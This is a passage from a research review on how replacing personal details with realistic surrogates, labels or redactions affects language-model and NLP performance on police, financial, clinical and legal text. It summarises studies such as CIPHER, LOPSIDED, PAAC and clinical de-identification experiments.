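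None of the five disguises was a realistic surrogate. The random strings come closest because they keep entities apart without a visible label, but a string such as "Xj92Lp" does not look like a city name. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a model reasons well about an invented patient with an ordinary name.

### Realistic surrogates in police, clinical and financial records

In *CIPHER*, Roy Chowdhury, Roy Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested text with the gaps filled in. They are a different team from the developers of Prϵϵmpt. They wrote 3,427 questions: 1,571 about Indian police reports, 1,356 about complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 500 about discharge notes from MIMIC-IV.

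Answering each question requires both a table and free text. For example, a question might ask how many reports from the Behal police station involve a missing person. The station is in a column of the table, but the model has to read each narrative to learn whether anyone is missing. In the main test, the model receives about 40 records, including all the ones it needs and others it should ignore.

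The three collections were redacted differently. For the police reports, the researchers ran Microsoft Presidio, a free detector, which replaced personal details with labels. The institutions that released the financial complaints and the discharge notes had already de-identified them, and the researchers left them as they were. For the second version of these two collections, GPT-5.5 wrote 895 different plausible surrogates for the missing details. The police reports did not need surrogates because the researchers still had the source text, and their second version may contain the original wording.

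CIPHER scores each answer in two ways. The first score, m, measures the answer's word overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. For the second, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, accepts or rejects the answer. A rejected answer scores 0 and an accepted one scores 2m/(1 + m), so an accepted answer with m = 0.5 scores 0.67. The judge agreed closely with human reviewers on 750 answers, but its instructions were lenient. Under them, an answer listing records 1, 2 and 283 was acceptable when the correct records were 283 and 285.

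The researchers compared the two versions using one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and seven methods of getting an answer from it. The table gives the average score out of 100, first on the redacted text and then on the filled-in text.

| Method | Police | Clinical | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question directly | 9.8 → 33.0 | 26.7 → 34.4 | 34.9 → 24.8 |
| Show two worked examples first | 32.8 → 31.0 | 25.8 → 32.8 | 37.4 → 21.2 |
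| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 31.0 → 31.0 | 26.5 → 34.2 | 37.1 → 21.3 |
| Split the question into smaller ones | 32.8 → 31.3 | 38.3 → 46.6 | 33.6 → 31.1 |
| Ask for a short program | 10.1 → 24.9 | 23.4 → 29.6 | 25.0 → 31.7 |
| WEAVER (the model plans operations on the table) | 19.5 → 23.4 | 21.8 → 22.2 | 26.4 → 36.4 |
| BlendSQL (database queries that call a model to read the text) | 14.3 → 28.8 | 35.9 → 24.3 | 21.7 → 11.3 |
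| Average change | +7.6 | +3.7 | −5.5 |

Filling in the gaps raised the score in 12 of the 21 combinations, lowered it in eight and left one unchanged.

### Why the three sectors diverged

Almost all of the gain for police reports comes from three methods that scored only 9.8 to 14.3 on the labelled text. The three prompting methods that already scored above 30 changed by less than two points. The labels seem to have badly hurt some methods but not others. The CIPHER team suggest that the labels removed the cues that connect a person in the narrative to the columns of the table.

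The drop in scores may also depend on the model. GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller open model, scored 30.2 when asked the same questions directly over the labelled reports, three times Llama's score. Since the filled-in police reports may contain the original wording, the 7.6-point gain mostly measures how much the labels lowered scores, and is little evidence of how well invented names would work.

The clinical result is better evidence for surrogates, because its surrogates were certainly invented. All five prompting methods gained 6 to 9 points. MIMIC-IV hides details behind identical underscores, so a model cannot distinguish one hidden doctor or date from another. Surrogates make them distinct again, which is probably why the scores rose. The effect resembles the gap that Deußer and colleagues found between a generic mark and numbered labels. However, BlendSQL lost 11.6 points on the same notes.

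In the financial complaints, five of the seven methods did worse. Word overlap with the reference answers rose by 5.3 points on average, but the share of answers the judge accepted fell by 7.6 points. The CIPHER team suggests that the invented names distracted the model. This fits their error analysis, in which the most common failure was choosing the wrong records, since each additional company or person in a complaint is something else the model can match by mistake.

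The surrogates might also have contradicted the tables. Each complaint has a company column, and GPT-5.5 could have invented a different company in the text. Two reviewers checked all 895 surrogates for such conflicts, but the published figure of 87.1% is how often the reviewers agreed with each other, not the share of surrogates they found consistent.

The sectors also differ in the form of redaction, the source of the filled-in text and the kinds of answer required. For example, lists make up 44% of the answers about complaints but 2.6% of those about discharge notes. The researchers did not vary these factors separately, so the results do not show that surrogates are bad for financial text in general or safe for hospital text.

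### Questions that only need the names to be consistent

Surrogates do much better when the answer depends on the relations within a text. In *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs*, Hou, Shang and colleagues (2025) divided the task into detecting a detail, generating a substitute and writing it into the text, and tried several methods for each step. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations in 1,000 examples from each of six datasets, and used Qwen2.5-14B as the outside model.

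In one example, a passage places vineyards between the Vosges and the Rhine Valley, and the model has to decide whether a statement follows from the passage, contradicts it or does neither. The program replaced the two places with the Eifel Mountains and the Danube River Basin. The model still answered correctly, because the same substitutes appeared in both the passage and the statement, and the answer didn't depend on the real geography.

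On this task, the best surrogates reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 83.0%. On questions about a passage, the score fell from 79.1 to 76.6. A much smaller model that a user could run privately scored 69.9% and 58.6 on the same two tasks with the original text, so disguising the text and using the stronger model was clearly better. Translation from German suffered proportionally more, with BLEU falling from 12.2 to 10.5. These figures probably understate the loss from replacing every sensitive detail, because the best detector Hou and colleagues used found only 65.7% of them and left about a third unchanged.

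Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026), in *Anonymous-by-Construction*, report a much larger advantage for surrogates over redaction. They asked GPT-3.5 questions about customer-service conversations, such as which names or e-mail addresses appeared, whether the customer was dissatisfied and whether the conversation had been cut short. They counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the original conversation. Accuracy was 95% with surrogates generated by a local model, compared with 57% for a redaction method.

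Those two figures come from different detectors as well as different replacements, so the fairer comparison uses the redaction method's own detector for both. Agreement was then 57% with deletion and 82% with substitutes in the same places. On questions about a name or other entity, agreement rose from 26% with deletion to 75% with substitutes. Redaction has to fail on such questions because it deletes the answer, whereas a stored table maps each surrogate back to the right name. The test therefore measures how well a model copies a name more than how well it reasons, and it covers only 50 conversations.

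Numbered labels can be restored too, and few studies compare them directly with surrogates. *Privacy- and Utility-Preserving NLP with Anonymized Data* makes this comparison, though for models trained on the altered text. A summariser trained on original news articles scored 42.8 on ROUGE-1, which measures the words that a summary shares with a reference summary. When the same detector was used to find the sensitive details, training on surrogates gave 41.9 and training on numbered labels gave 41.6. The 0.3-point difference gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

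### Questions that need the real value

Replacing a name can make the answer wrong when the answer depends on that name. *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (Serenari and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the population of Chicago. If a program replaces Chicago with Los Angeles, the model gives the population of Los Angeles, about 3.8 million. The program then changes the name back, and the user reads that Chicago has 3.8 million inhabitants, over a million too many. Changing the name back removes the only sign of the error, whereas a label in place of the city's name would have produced an obvious failure.

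Serenari and Lee's program, LOPSIDED, is designed to replace only the details that do not affect the answer. To test it, three graduate students labelled 1,195 names and places in 866 real ChatGPT prompts, and judged that 748 of them, or 63%, mattered to the answer. The share was 92% for cities and countries but 39% for people. LOPSIDED wrongly replaced one-fifth as many relevant details as the comparison programs did. GPT-4o mini rated the answers produced with LOPSIDED 9.19 out of 10, compared with 9.32 for answers to the original prompts and 7.29 for answers produced with a version of Presidio that uses indexed placeholders.

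LOPSIDED protects privacy less well than a program that tries to replace every detail. It missed 8% of the details it should have replaced, compared with 3% for the other program. That 8% counts only details that do not matter to the answer. The remaining 63% of details do matter, and LOPSIDED deliberately sends them to the outside model, so a user who asks about a rare illness in a named small town would reveal the town. The students agreed with one another only about 75% of the time on which details matter, so even people find this hard to decide.

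Replacing a sensitive detail with an invented one can also hurt a model's answer more than removing it. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took 384 prompts with five sensitive statements each and either removed a statement or replaced it with a made-up one. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the prompts, and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the replies. When the user wanted a task carried out, removing a health detail barely changed the score (+0.19). Replacing the detail scored 14.04 points lower than removing it, which implies a loss of nearly 14 points relative to the original prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model basing its answer on the invented illness.

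Replacement did slightly better than removal elsewhere. It scored 1.64 points higher for health details in personal conversations, where the model could respond with sympathy to something specific, and 1.33 points higher for financial details in problem solving, where an invented figure let the model show the calculation. The scores have no natural unit, and some of the averages may rest on few cases, since the 1,920 statements are divided among 42 combinations of purpose and type of detail, or about 46 each on average.

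Replacing numbers can prevent a program from recovering the result of a calculation. *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent. If a program disguises these amounts as $1,500 and $980, the model subtracts them and answers $520. The program stores a table matching each disguised amount to the original, but the table has no entry for 520, so the program cannot recover the true answer of $234.

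Yuan and colleagues therefore replace the amounts with labels that describe their role, BALANCE and RENT. The outside model cannot do the calculation itself, so it writes an instruction to subtract RENT from BALANCE, which the user's device carries out with the real numbers. In three tests with strict privacy settings, this approach was 15% to 36% more accurate on average than earlier methods that divide the work between a device and an outside model. It might also have worked for the euro question, since a device that knows both prices can compare them. The approach works only when the model can describe the calculation without seeing the values, and the labels still reveal that Alice has a bank balance and pays rent.

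### Similar wording does not make an answer correct

Jathanna's SurrogateShield achieves a very good score, but that score leaves open whether language models reason as well over disguised text. The program runs on the user's computer and looks for 22 types of personal detail in three stages. Fixed patterns catch structured values such as card numbers, a name recogniser finds people and places, and a small neural model checks the doubtful cases. The Faker library then supplies a surrogate of the same type that passes the same format checks, so a fake card number has a valid check digit. The program stores each original detail and its surrogate in an encrypted table, with a separate key for each conversation.

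The program searches the model's answer first for the complete surrogate, then for parts of it in case the model used only a first name, and finally for near matches. It searches for parts only if it has not found the complete surrogate, because otherwise it might restore "Ashley Wise" and then also rewrite "Ashley County".

Jathanna also tries to keep details needed for the answer. The program keeps "Wyoming" in a question about the state's tax benefits but replaces it in a statement that someone lives there. If a user asks for pharmacies near an address, it shifts the house number by 2 to 8, so that the results are still nearby. It does not use this lighter treatment when the message mentions sensitive subjects such as abortion or immigration.

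Jathanna measured usefulness by using BERTScore to compare 1,123 synthetic queries, written by a language model, with their disguised versions. Surrogates scored 94.85% and Presidio's typed placeholders 81.59%, where 100% means an unaltered query. The 13-point gap is consistent across the queries, but it measures only how similar the disguised queries are to the originals, because the calculation doesn't include any model's answers.

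BERTScore works by turning each word into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. The program matches each word of the altered text to its most similar word in the original, and does the same in the other direction. If c₁ … cₘ are the vectors of the altered text and r₁ … rₙ those of the original, then

P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(cᵢ, rⱼ) and R = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(cᵢ, rⱼ),

and the score is 2PR/(P + R). The cosine is close to 1 for words with similar uses. One city name is used much like another, so "What is the population of Los Angeles?" is very similar to the same question about Chicago. Typed placeholders score lower because [PERSON] is an unusual word, even where the model does not need the name.

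The average also weights every word equally. In a long medical question, changing the patient's sex from female to male alters one word in a hundred but may change the diagnosis. SurrogateShield can make this change because it draws gender replacements from a small pool that includes both sexes.

A disguised question can score 95% on BERTScore and still have a completely different answer from the original, so BERTScore cannot be the lower bound on usefulness that Jathanna describes. He acknowledges that it does not measure the quality of answers and leaves a study with users to future work.

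Similarity and fluency scores were misleading in several experiments. In CIPHER, filling in the gaps raised the answers' word overlap with the reference in 18 of 21 combinations, but the judge's acceptance rate moved in the opposite direction in eight. Hou and colleagues compared simple substitution with having a small model rewrite the whole text and adjust the wording around each surrogate. The rewritten text was more fluent by their automatic measure, but with the same detector and source of surrogates, the score on questions about a passage fell from 76.6 to 66.5, perhaps because the rewriting changed more than the names. Sadani and Kumar saw the same pattern in their training experiment, where the more natural text produced the weaker detector.

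LOPSIDED also did best on ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words its answers share with GPT-4's answers to the original prompts. Comparing answers is better than comparing questions, but shared wording is an unreliable sign of correctness, because a correct answer in different words scores badly and one with a single wrong number scores well. A convincing test needs questions with known answers, which are the main strength of CIPHER and the benchmarks that Deußer and colleagues used.

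### The tested models are old

Research published in 2026 still relies mostly on earlier models. Deußer and colleagues tested models from 2024, the surrogate comparison in CIPHER also used a 2024 model, and Albanese and colleagues used GPT-3.5. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. *PromptGraph* (2026), which measures accuracy on disguised medical questions, uses the small open models Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B.

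A stronger model could make better use of disguised text, or it could rely more on the details that the disguise removes, as Deußer and colleagues suspect. The CIPHER team tested two models on redacted records, using a sample of the police and financial questions. The judge accepted 73% to 87% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 21% to 43% of those from Qwen 3, an open model with 80 billion parameters. The judge belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have raised that model's scores, but the gap is wide. The researchers did not give Gemini 2.5 Pro the filled-in records, so it is unknown whether surrogates would still help or harm a model that already copes with most of the redacted ones.

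## Does clinical text keep its value when identifiers are replaced?

Replacing the identifiers in hospital notes only slightly reduces performance on the clinical tasks researchers have tested most, such as assigning diagnosis codes or finding drug names. Performance drops when software replaces a patient's age with a poorly chosen one or mistakes a clinical word for a name. Most of the older evidence is about models trained on altered notes, rather than already trained models reading them.

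### Models trained on altered notes

Yeniterzi, Aberdeen and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of personal identifier resynthesis on clinical text de-identification*, used records from more than 500 patients of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the US. Their software replaced the real identifiers with invented ones, a process they call resynthesis. They then trained and tested a detector on every combination of real and resynthesised notes. The table gives the detector's F1 scores.

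| Training notes | Tested on real notes | Tested on resynthesised notes |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.960 | 0.862 |
| Resynthesised | 0.728 | 0.980 |

The detector did well when trained and tested on the same kind of notes. Its score fell to 0.862 when it was trained on real notes and tested on resynthesised ones, and to 0.728 when it was trained on resynthesised notes and tested on real ones. Yeniterzi and colleagues attribute the losses to the invented identifiers, which are more regular than real ones. A detector trained only on regular names and dates will probably miss some of the abbreviated and misspelt ones that clinicians write.

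Later researchers saw the same weakness. Vakili and colleagues (2024) describe a Swedish experiment in which a detector's recall on real notes dropped from 85% to 50% when it was trained on altered notes. It mainly missed places, care units and full dates. Sadani and Kumar's detector, trained on Faker's surrogates, had the same problem.

Surrogates should harm identifier detection more than any other task, because a detector has to recognise the words that the software has changed. A model that looks for diagnoses or drugs relies on different words. Another Swedish experiment in the same account trained models to find clinical terms in notes that researchers had altered in four ways. Surrogates did the least harm, followed by generic masks and category labels, and deleting every sentence with an identifier did the most. At a normal setting, the detector had affected only about 1% of the clinical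 terms.

In *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, with more than two million patient records from a Swedish hospital. They continued training a general Swedish version of BERT, a small masked language model, on three versions of the records: the original text, a version with 84 million details replaced by surrogates, and a version without any sentence in which the detector had found something (14% of all sentences). They then trained each model further on small sets of labelled real notes and tested it on six tasks. The table shows the F1 scores.

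| Task | General model | Trained on original records | Trained on surrogates | Trained with sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Find identifiers | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Find clinical terms | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Judge how certain a diagnosis is, per note | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Judge how certain a diagnosis is, per mention | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
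| Recognise drug side effects | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |

Training on hospital records improved the general model on every task, and the surrogate version kept all of that improvement on the first five. The sixth task provides little evidence because no model scored as high as 0.2.

On test data, fewer than half of the words the detector marked as ages were ages, so the surrogates must have corrupted many ordinary numbers without visible harm, which strengthens the result. But the detector also found only 35% of the real ages and 55% of the full dates. Most ages in the "surrogate" records were therefore still the true ones, so the experiment cannot show what replacing all of them would do.

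The 2022 study used real labelled notes for each task. In 2024, Vakili and colleagues also replaced identifiers in the labelled notes, and trained 300 models on five tasks. Of 150 comparisons between versions, 126 showed no statistically significant difference. In three of the other 24, a model that had learned from the original records did better with real labelled notes than with altered ones, each time with only one of the two detectors. However, the researchers tested the models trained on surrogates on notes that also contained surrogates. Yeniterzi and colleagues' detector did best in that situation, so the 2024 study does not show how these models would perform on real notes.

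Ben Cheikh Larbi, Burchardt and Roller (2022), in *Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?*, did test on unaltered notes. They altered the training notes in seven ways and measured the effect on six English datasets, which covered five kinds of task:

- Covering identifiers with "XXXX" changed scores by between −1.2% and +1.6%.
- Covering every number cost 5.1% on a dataset about medication, where doses and strengths are numbers, and less than 1% on the others.
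- Swapping diseases, symptoms and drugs for random synonyms cost at most 2.5%.
- Merging the documents of four patients into one cost up to 37%.

None of the seven methods replaced identifiers with realistic surrogates. Two of the datasets also consist of sentences from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the MIMIC hospital notes, from which identifiers had already been removed. The software had little left to mask in those sentences, so the tiny effect of masking with "XXXX" is weak evidence about notes that contain many names.

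### Altering what a finished model reads

In almost all of these experiments, researchers changed the text a model was trained on. A doctor who replaces identifiers in a prompt changes the input to an already trained model, which can fail for different reasons.

When a model trains on millions of surrogates, one odd value hardly matters because other notes outweigh it. But the model can learn a pattern that runs through all the surrogates, which can cause errors on real notes. A trained model that reads one altered letter learns nothing lasting from it, but has only that letter to go on. If the surrogate age is wrong for the illness, the advice may be wrong too. The Swedish result with 84 million replacements is therefore little help to a doctor who wants to know whether one altered letter will lead to good advice.

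Of Yeniterzi and colleagues' four scores, only the 0.862 comes from a detector trained on original text and tested on altered text. That detector was trained on Vanderbilt's own records, with their local names and formats, whereas a commercial language model is trained on a far wider range of text. Bao and colleagues therefore tested 11 already trained, general-purpose detectors, nine of them language models, on 1,750 documents before and after a commercial tool inserted surrogates.

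### Showing that a difference is small

An ordinary significance test checks whether a difference could be zero. A non-significant result may mean that the difference is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. The 2024 Swedish study compared only ten scores with ten others each time, so it could easily have missed a small loss. In very large studies, almost any difference is significant, however small.

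Equivalence testing, which drug regulators use to compare a generic medicine with the original, asks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. Bao and colleagues applied it in four steps:

1. Choose a margin, the largest change that would not matter. They chose 2 percentage points in either direction.
2. Run the same detector on each original detail and on its surrogate, and calculate the change in recall, Δ = recall(altered) − recall(original).
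3. Draw a new random sample of the documents 5,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculate Δ each time. The middle 90% of the results form an interval that reflects how much Δ depends on the particular documents.
4. Accept the two versions as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2.

Step 4 amounts to two tests, each with a 5% risk of error, which is why the interval covers 90%. One test rules out a loss larger than the margin, and the other rules out a gain larger than the margin.

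The detectors found 75.9% of the original details and 74.7% of their surrogates. The change was −1.24 points (interval −1.65 to −0.84), so the versions passed. The difference would still be significant in an ordinary test, because the interval excludes zero. Both results are correct, since surrogates are slightly harder to find but the average loss is small.

Some individual results changed more than the average. Only two of the 11 detectors passed individually, and one lost 4 points. The Spanish case reports, the more realistic of the two clinical collections, failed with an interval from −2.43 to −1.30. The pooled result also failed when Bao and colleagues counted a detail as found only if the detector marked exactly the right characters. They acknowledge that they chose the 2-point margin by convention and did not derive it from any clinical need.

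Individual answers change partly because the detectors are noisy. When the researchers ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same text, 4% to 5% of its answers differed between runs, compared with 8% to 9% between the original and the altered text. The choice of surrogate also affects detection. When the researchers replaced 335 surrogates that a detector had missed with different invented values, it found 71% of the new ones.

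The result matters to a hospital that runs a second detector as a safety net, because the share of replaced details that the second detector misses rises from 24.1% to 25.3%. But finding names is not a clinical task, so the result doesn't show whether a model still understands the patient.

### Diagnoses survive, ages may not

For that reason, Bao and colleagues also gave 250 Spanish case reports to three small open models, two versions of Qwen 3.5 and one of Gemma 4. The models had to identify each patient's sex and age group, and decide whether the patient had a diagnosis in each of eight chapters of ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes. Each chapter covers a broad group, such as diseases of the circulatory system. The table shows how many points each model's accuracy changed from its accuracy on the original text. Results are given as a range across the three models.

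| What replaced the values | Diagnosis chapter | Sex | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial surrogates | −0.2 to +0.5 | 0.0 to +0.8 | −2.4 to +2.0 |
| Random surrogates from Faker | −0.4 to +0.2 | −1.2 to +0.4 | −23.0 to −14.1 |
| Asterisks | −0.3 to 0.0 | −6.5 to −0.4 | −7.3 to −5.2 |

No method changed diagnosis accuracy by as much as one point, and the uncertainty intervals also stayed within one point. This is good evidence that identifiers matter little for sorting patients into broad disease groups. The results don't show that surrogates are better than asterisks, since asterisks did no harm either.

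The methods do differ in how they handle age. Faker can replace a child's age with a pensioner's, while the commercial tool kept ages close to the originals. Any program that moves an age by only a few years should do about as well, so the comparison supports careful surrogates in general more than this product. That matters because Bao and colleagues work for the company that sells the tool, although they have published their data and scripts.

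Replacing every identifier might reduce the text's value more. Across all seven collections, the tool changed only about two in five of the annotated ages and one in sixteen mentions of a patient's sex. The asterisks and random values went into the same places, so the models could often read the true value elsewhere in the report.

Two of the researchers also examined 197 of the commercial surrogates. They agreed that 65% were well formed and 23% were defective, and disagreed about the rest. Twelve surrogates contradicted their context, a category that covers conflicts with the patient's stated age or sex.

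### Surrogates and placeholders in the same positions

Most studies change the detector and the replacement together, so it is unclear which one caused any loss. Maier and colleagues avoided this by putting surrogates and typed placeholders in the same positions. They combined 15 detectors in several ways. The "permissive" combination replaced anything that at least one detector marked, and the "precise" combination required eight detectors to agree.

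Two clinical tasks on the cardiology letters showed small losses. In the first, finding medication, the models scored 0.371 on the original letters and 0.364 on letters with surrogates under the precise rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the permissive rule the score fell to 0.346, which is probably not due to chance. The test is limited because the models already missed most of the medication in the original letters, so their scores had little room to fall.

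In the second task, the models had to recognise which section of the letter a passage came from. They scored 0.749 on the original text. The score fell by 0.038 with placeholders and by about twice as much, 0.072, with surrogates. Maier and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is that when a heading is wrongly marked as a name, replacing it with an invented surname misleads the model, whereas [PERSON] at least shows that something was removed.

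These results reverse the impression left by the entity-agreement scores, which were 0.611 for surrogates and 0.004 for placeholders. Those scores reflect how a name-finding program handles [PERSON], not whether a clinician or a model can still use the letter. Maier and colleagues conclude that surrogates are needed to preserve information about individual words, while placeholders preserve more about whole documents. Their conclusion about documents rests on the section task, but the one about words rests mostly on the agreement scores, since they report no medication score for placeholders.

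The detector's precision had a larger effect than the medication and section results suggest. On court judgments, agreement with surrogates was 0.478 under the permissive rule and 0.898 under the precise one. On company e-mails, it rose from 0.330 to 0.754 under the precise rule. Much of the apparent damage from surrogates comes from replacing words that were never sensitive.

Maier and colleagues left every date in the letters unchanged, although dates make up 84.7% of the annotated identifying words. Their results therefore do not show how well models can follow a patient's treatment over time when dates are altered.

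### Clinical words removed by mistake

Doctors' judgments are a better test than similarity scores of whether a wrongly removed word mattered. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) ran several detectors on 204 Canadian rheumatology referral letters and 2,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. For three detectors on each collection, they sampled 500 words or phrases that the detector had removed even though the text identified nobody. A physician and a computer scientist decided whether each removal changed the clinical meaning, and physicians then rated how serious the change was.

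The last column of the table is a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the share of harmful removals by the total number of wrongly removed words and dividing by the number of documents.

| Documents | System | Harmful, out of 500 | Rated serious | Estimated harmful removals per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral letters | Llama 3.3 | 89 | 67 | 2.1 |
| Referral letters | Deidentify, adapted | 22 | 15 | 4.0 |
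| Referral letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 14 | 10 | 4.1 |
| Discharge summaries | Llama 3.3 | 252 | 195 | 12.6 |
| Discharge summaries | Deidentify | 444 | 387 | 13.9 |
| Discharge summaries | ClinicalBERT | 263 | 218 | 4.3 |

Llama 3.3, a general language model, seems to have destroyed the least clinical information per referral letter, although a larger share of its mistakes were harmful (third column). It wrongly removed about 2,400 words from the letters, whereas the other two systems wrongly removed 18,000 to 30,000. Many of the words those two systems removed were probably the names of doctors and clinics, which the researchers had not counted as sensitive and whose loss does not affect treatment.

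Aghakasiri and colleagues also tested an automatic measure of lost information. A program predicts diagnosis codes from the original and the de-identified note, and the measure is the overlap between the two lists. On 20 notes that people had checked sentence by sentence, its correlation with the human judgments was −0.34 on the referral letters, which is the wrong direction, and 0.04 on the discharge summaries. The measure can miss lost details about a patient's history, family situation or job, which can affect treatment without changing any diagnosis code. The diagnosis tests of Bao and colleagues and of the Swedish group probably miss such losses too, so a stable diagnosis score does not show that the rest of the note is intact. A language model that compared short passages of the two versions agreed better with the human judgments, with correlations of 0.78 on the letters and 0.40 on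 the summaries.

The systems in that study removed words. Surrogates would make the same mistakes harder to see, as Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Morpheus*. They ran their program for Greek hospital notes on 500 synthetic discharge notes in which clinicians had marked 6,747 clinical items that had to stay unchanged. The program altered 2.8% of them. It kept more than 99% of diagnoses and procedures but only 80% of eponyms, which are medical terms that contain a person's name, such as Parkinson's disease. Drug names and eponyms made up three-quarters of the altered items, because both look like proper names.

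The program replaces whatever it marks with an invented person, place or street, so it never turns one drug into another. But when it marks a clinical term by mistake, the clinical fact disappears and nothing in the text shows the replacement. If "Parkinson's disease" became "Vogt's disease", a reader might take it for a rare illness. Rorris and colleagues intend the program for collecting research data, where such an error would leave a missing or unusable value. The error could be worse in a letter that a model uses to advise on treatment.

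### The age of an infant

A correct replacement can also lose information if it is too coarse. Many programs give ages in whole years, so a two-month-old becomes "0 years old", and a paediatrician can no longer tell a newborn from a child about to walk. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) presents a program built for Belgian hospitals that keeps whole years for older patients and uses progressively finer units for young children and newborns.

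The usual rule of shifting ages by a few years also fails for children. The Swedish program moves each age up or down by a small random number of years. A two-year shift hardly matters for a 71-year-old, but it turns a one-year-old into a three-year-old, who has a different normal heart rate and needs different drug doses.

Like TIDE 2.0, Hellemans and colleagues' program shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount. Shifting a vague date such as "May 2023" by ten days gives 11 May to 10 June, so the program writes "May/June 2023" instead of inventing an exact day, which would make the text look more precise than the original.

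The researchers tested these rules on every age and date that people had already marked. The rules failed on 0.8% of them in hospital notes and 3.0% in general practice notes, mostly because of unusual formats. When the program had to find the ages and dates itself, the failure rates were 3.4% and 6.0%. Its detector removed only 0.24% of the other text in the hospital notes, mostly extra characters at the edges of real identifiers. The program therefore usually follows its rules, but Hellemans and colleagues did not test whether a model gives better advice about an infant when it knows the age in weeks. A more exact age also makes a child easier to identify.

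### Diagnosis and treatment remain largely untested

Most of the tasks above require a model to recognise something in the text, such as a drug, the heading a passage belongs to, or the broad group of a disease. The answer is usually in a few nearby words, which are rarely identifiers. Small losses on these tasks are therefore expected, and they are little guide to how replacing identifiers affects a model's reasoning about the whole patient.

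Diagnosis in several steps is different because a doctor weighs the patient's age, job, travel and earlier illnesses, orders a test, and revises the diagnosis when the result arrives. Choosing a treatment depends on the patient's age and other medication, and sometimes on how many days have passed since the last dose. De-identification software alters several of these details. Replacing ages with random ones lowered scores by up to 23 points for classifying age groups but did not lower them for classifying diagnosis chapters, so a model can classify the illness correctly while getting the patient's age wrong.

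None of the clinical studies described here measures whether realistic surrogates change a model's treatment advice. Deußer and colleagues came closer by using medical exam questions, many of which require reasoning about a patient, but they replaced sensitive details with numbered labels rather than surrogates. CIPHER filled discharge notes with surrogates, but its questions mostly require a model to look up and combine facts from records.

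Researchers could use existing methods to test whether clinical text keeps its value. They would give the same model the original case, a version with surrogates and a version with indexed placeholders, then ask physicians to judge the diagnosis and treatment without knowing which version the model had read. The margin for equivalence would need to be based on harm to patients. A two-point drop in performance may be acceptable for finding names, but two more wrong answers in every hundred would probably be too many for choosing the dose of a blood thinner.

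## What does the legal evidence show?

Researchers have studied the effects of replacing sensitive details much less in legal text than in clinical text. The existing legal tests mostly cover summarising judgments, recognising names in them and predicting their outcomes, and the replacements usually reduced performance only slightly. None of the tests involves applying a legal rule to a judgment or contract that contains surrogates. Surrogate dates would probably cause the most problems in that task, because a legal right can depend on a single day.

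### What makes legal text different

Unlike a discharge letter, which is about one patient, a judgment or contract involves at least two parties, and their roles matter more than their names. Maier and colleagues report that judgments of the European Court of Human Rights usually name an applicant once and then refer to the person by role a median of 17 times. Contracts often do the same, naming the parties at the start and then calling them "the Landlord" and "the Tenant". Surrogate names should therefore do little harm if the software keeps the parties distinct. Beskorovainyi's early program failed to do this when it merged a landlord with a tenant.

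Most of the sensitive details in a court judgment are dates and other facts rather than names. For the Text Anonymization Benchmark, Pilán and colleagues had twelve law students read the introduction and statement of facts in 1,268 judgments. The students marked every personal detail, then chose which ones to mask so that nobody could identify one particular person. They masked about 68% of the details. More than 93% of the masked details were quasi-identifiers, which can identify someone only in combination with other information, and about half of those were dates, times or durations. The students masked 90% of all dates, but only 32% of organisations.

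In one of these judgments, a microbiologist complains about how long the proceedings over his dismissal took. The guidelines tell students to mask dates that outsiders could discover, such as the date of a hospital admission, so masking might remove the facts that such a complaint depends on.

Context also determines what is sensitive. Niklaus, Mamié and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Anonymization of Swiss Federal Supreme Court Rulings*, explain that "Zurich" must be removed when it is part of an insurance company's name but can stay when it means the city. They trained detectors on 119,156 rulings that paralegals had already anonymised. The best one found 92.6% of the sensitive terms. When the program replaced every occurrence of a detected term in a ruling, that share rose to 94.9%, but precision fell from 92.3% to 83.1%. Replacing every "Zurich" in this way will probably rename the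 city as well as the insurer.

Privacy rules written for hospitals are a poor fit for legal decisions. *Pile of Law* (2022), which presents a large collection of legal text, reports that tools based on the US health privacy law flagged virtually all of them, and that 99% contained dates.

### How the benchmark measures usefulness

Pilán and colleagues score protection and usefulness separately. They measure protection by recall, with one score for direct identifiers and another for quasi-identifiers. A detail counts as protected only if the program masks every mention of it.

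For usefulness they measure precision, giving more weight to words that are hard to guess. A masked language model estimates the probability Pr(t) of each masked word t from the rest of the document, and the word's information content is

IC(t) = −log Pr(t).

The score is the share of the masked words' total information content that comes from words a student also masked, averaged over the students. Masking an unusual medical term unnecessarily therefore lowers the score much more than masking "the", which has almost no effect.

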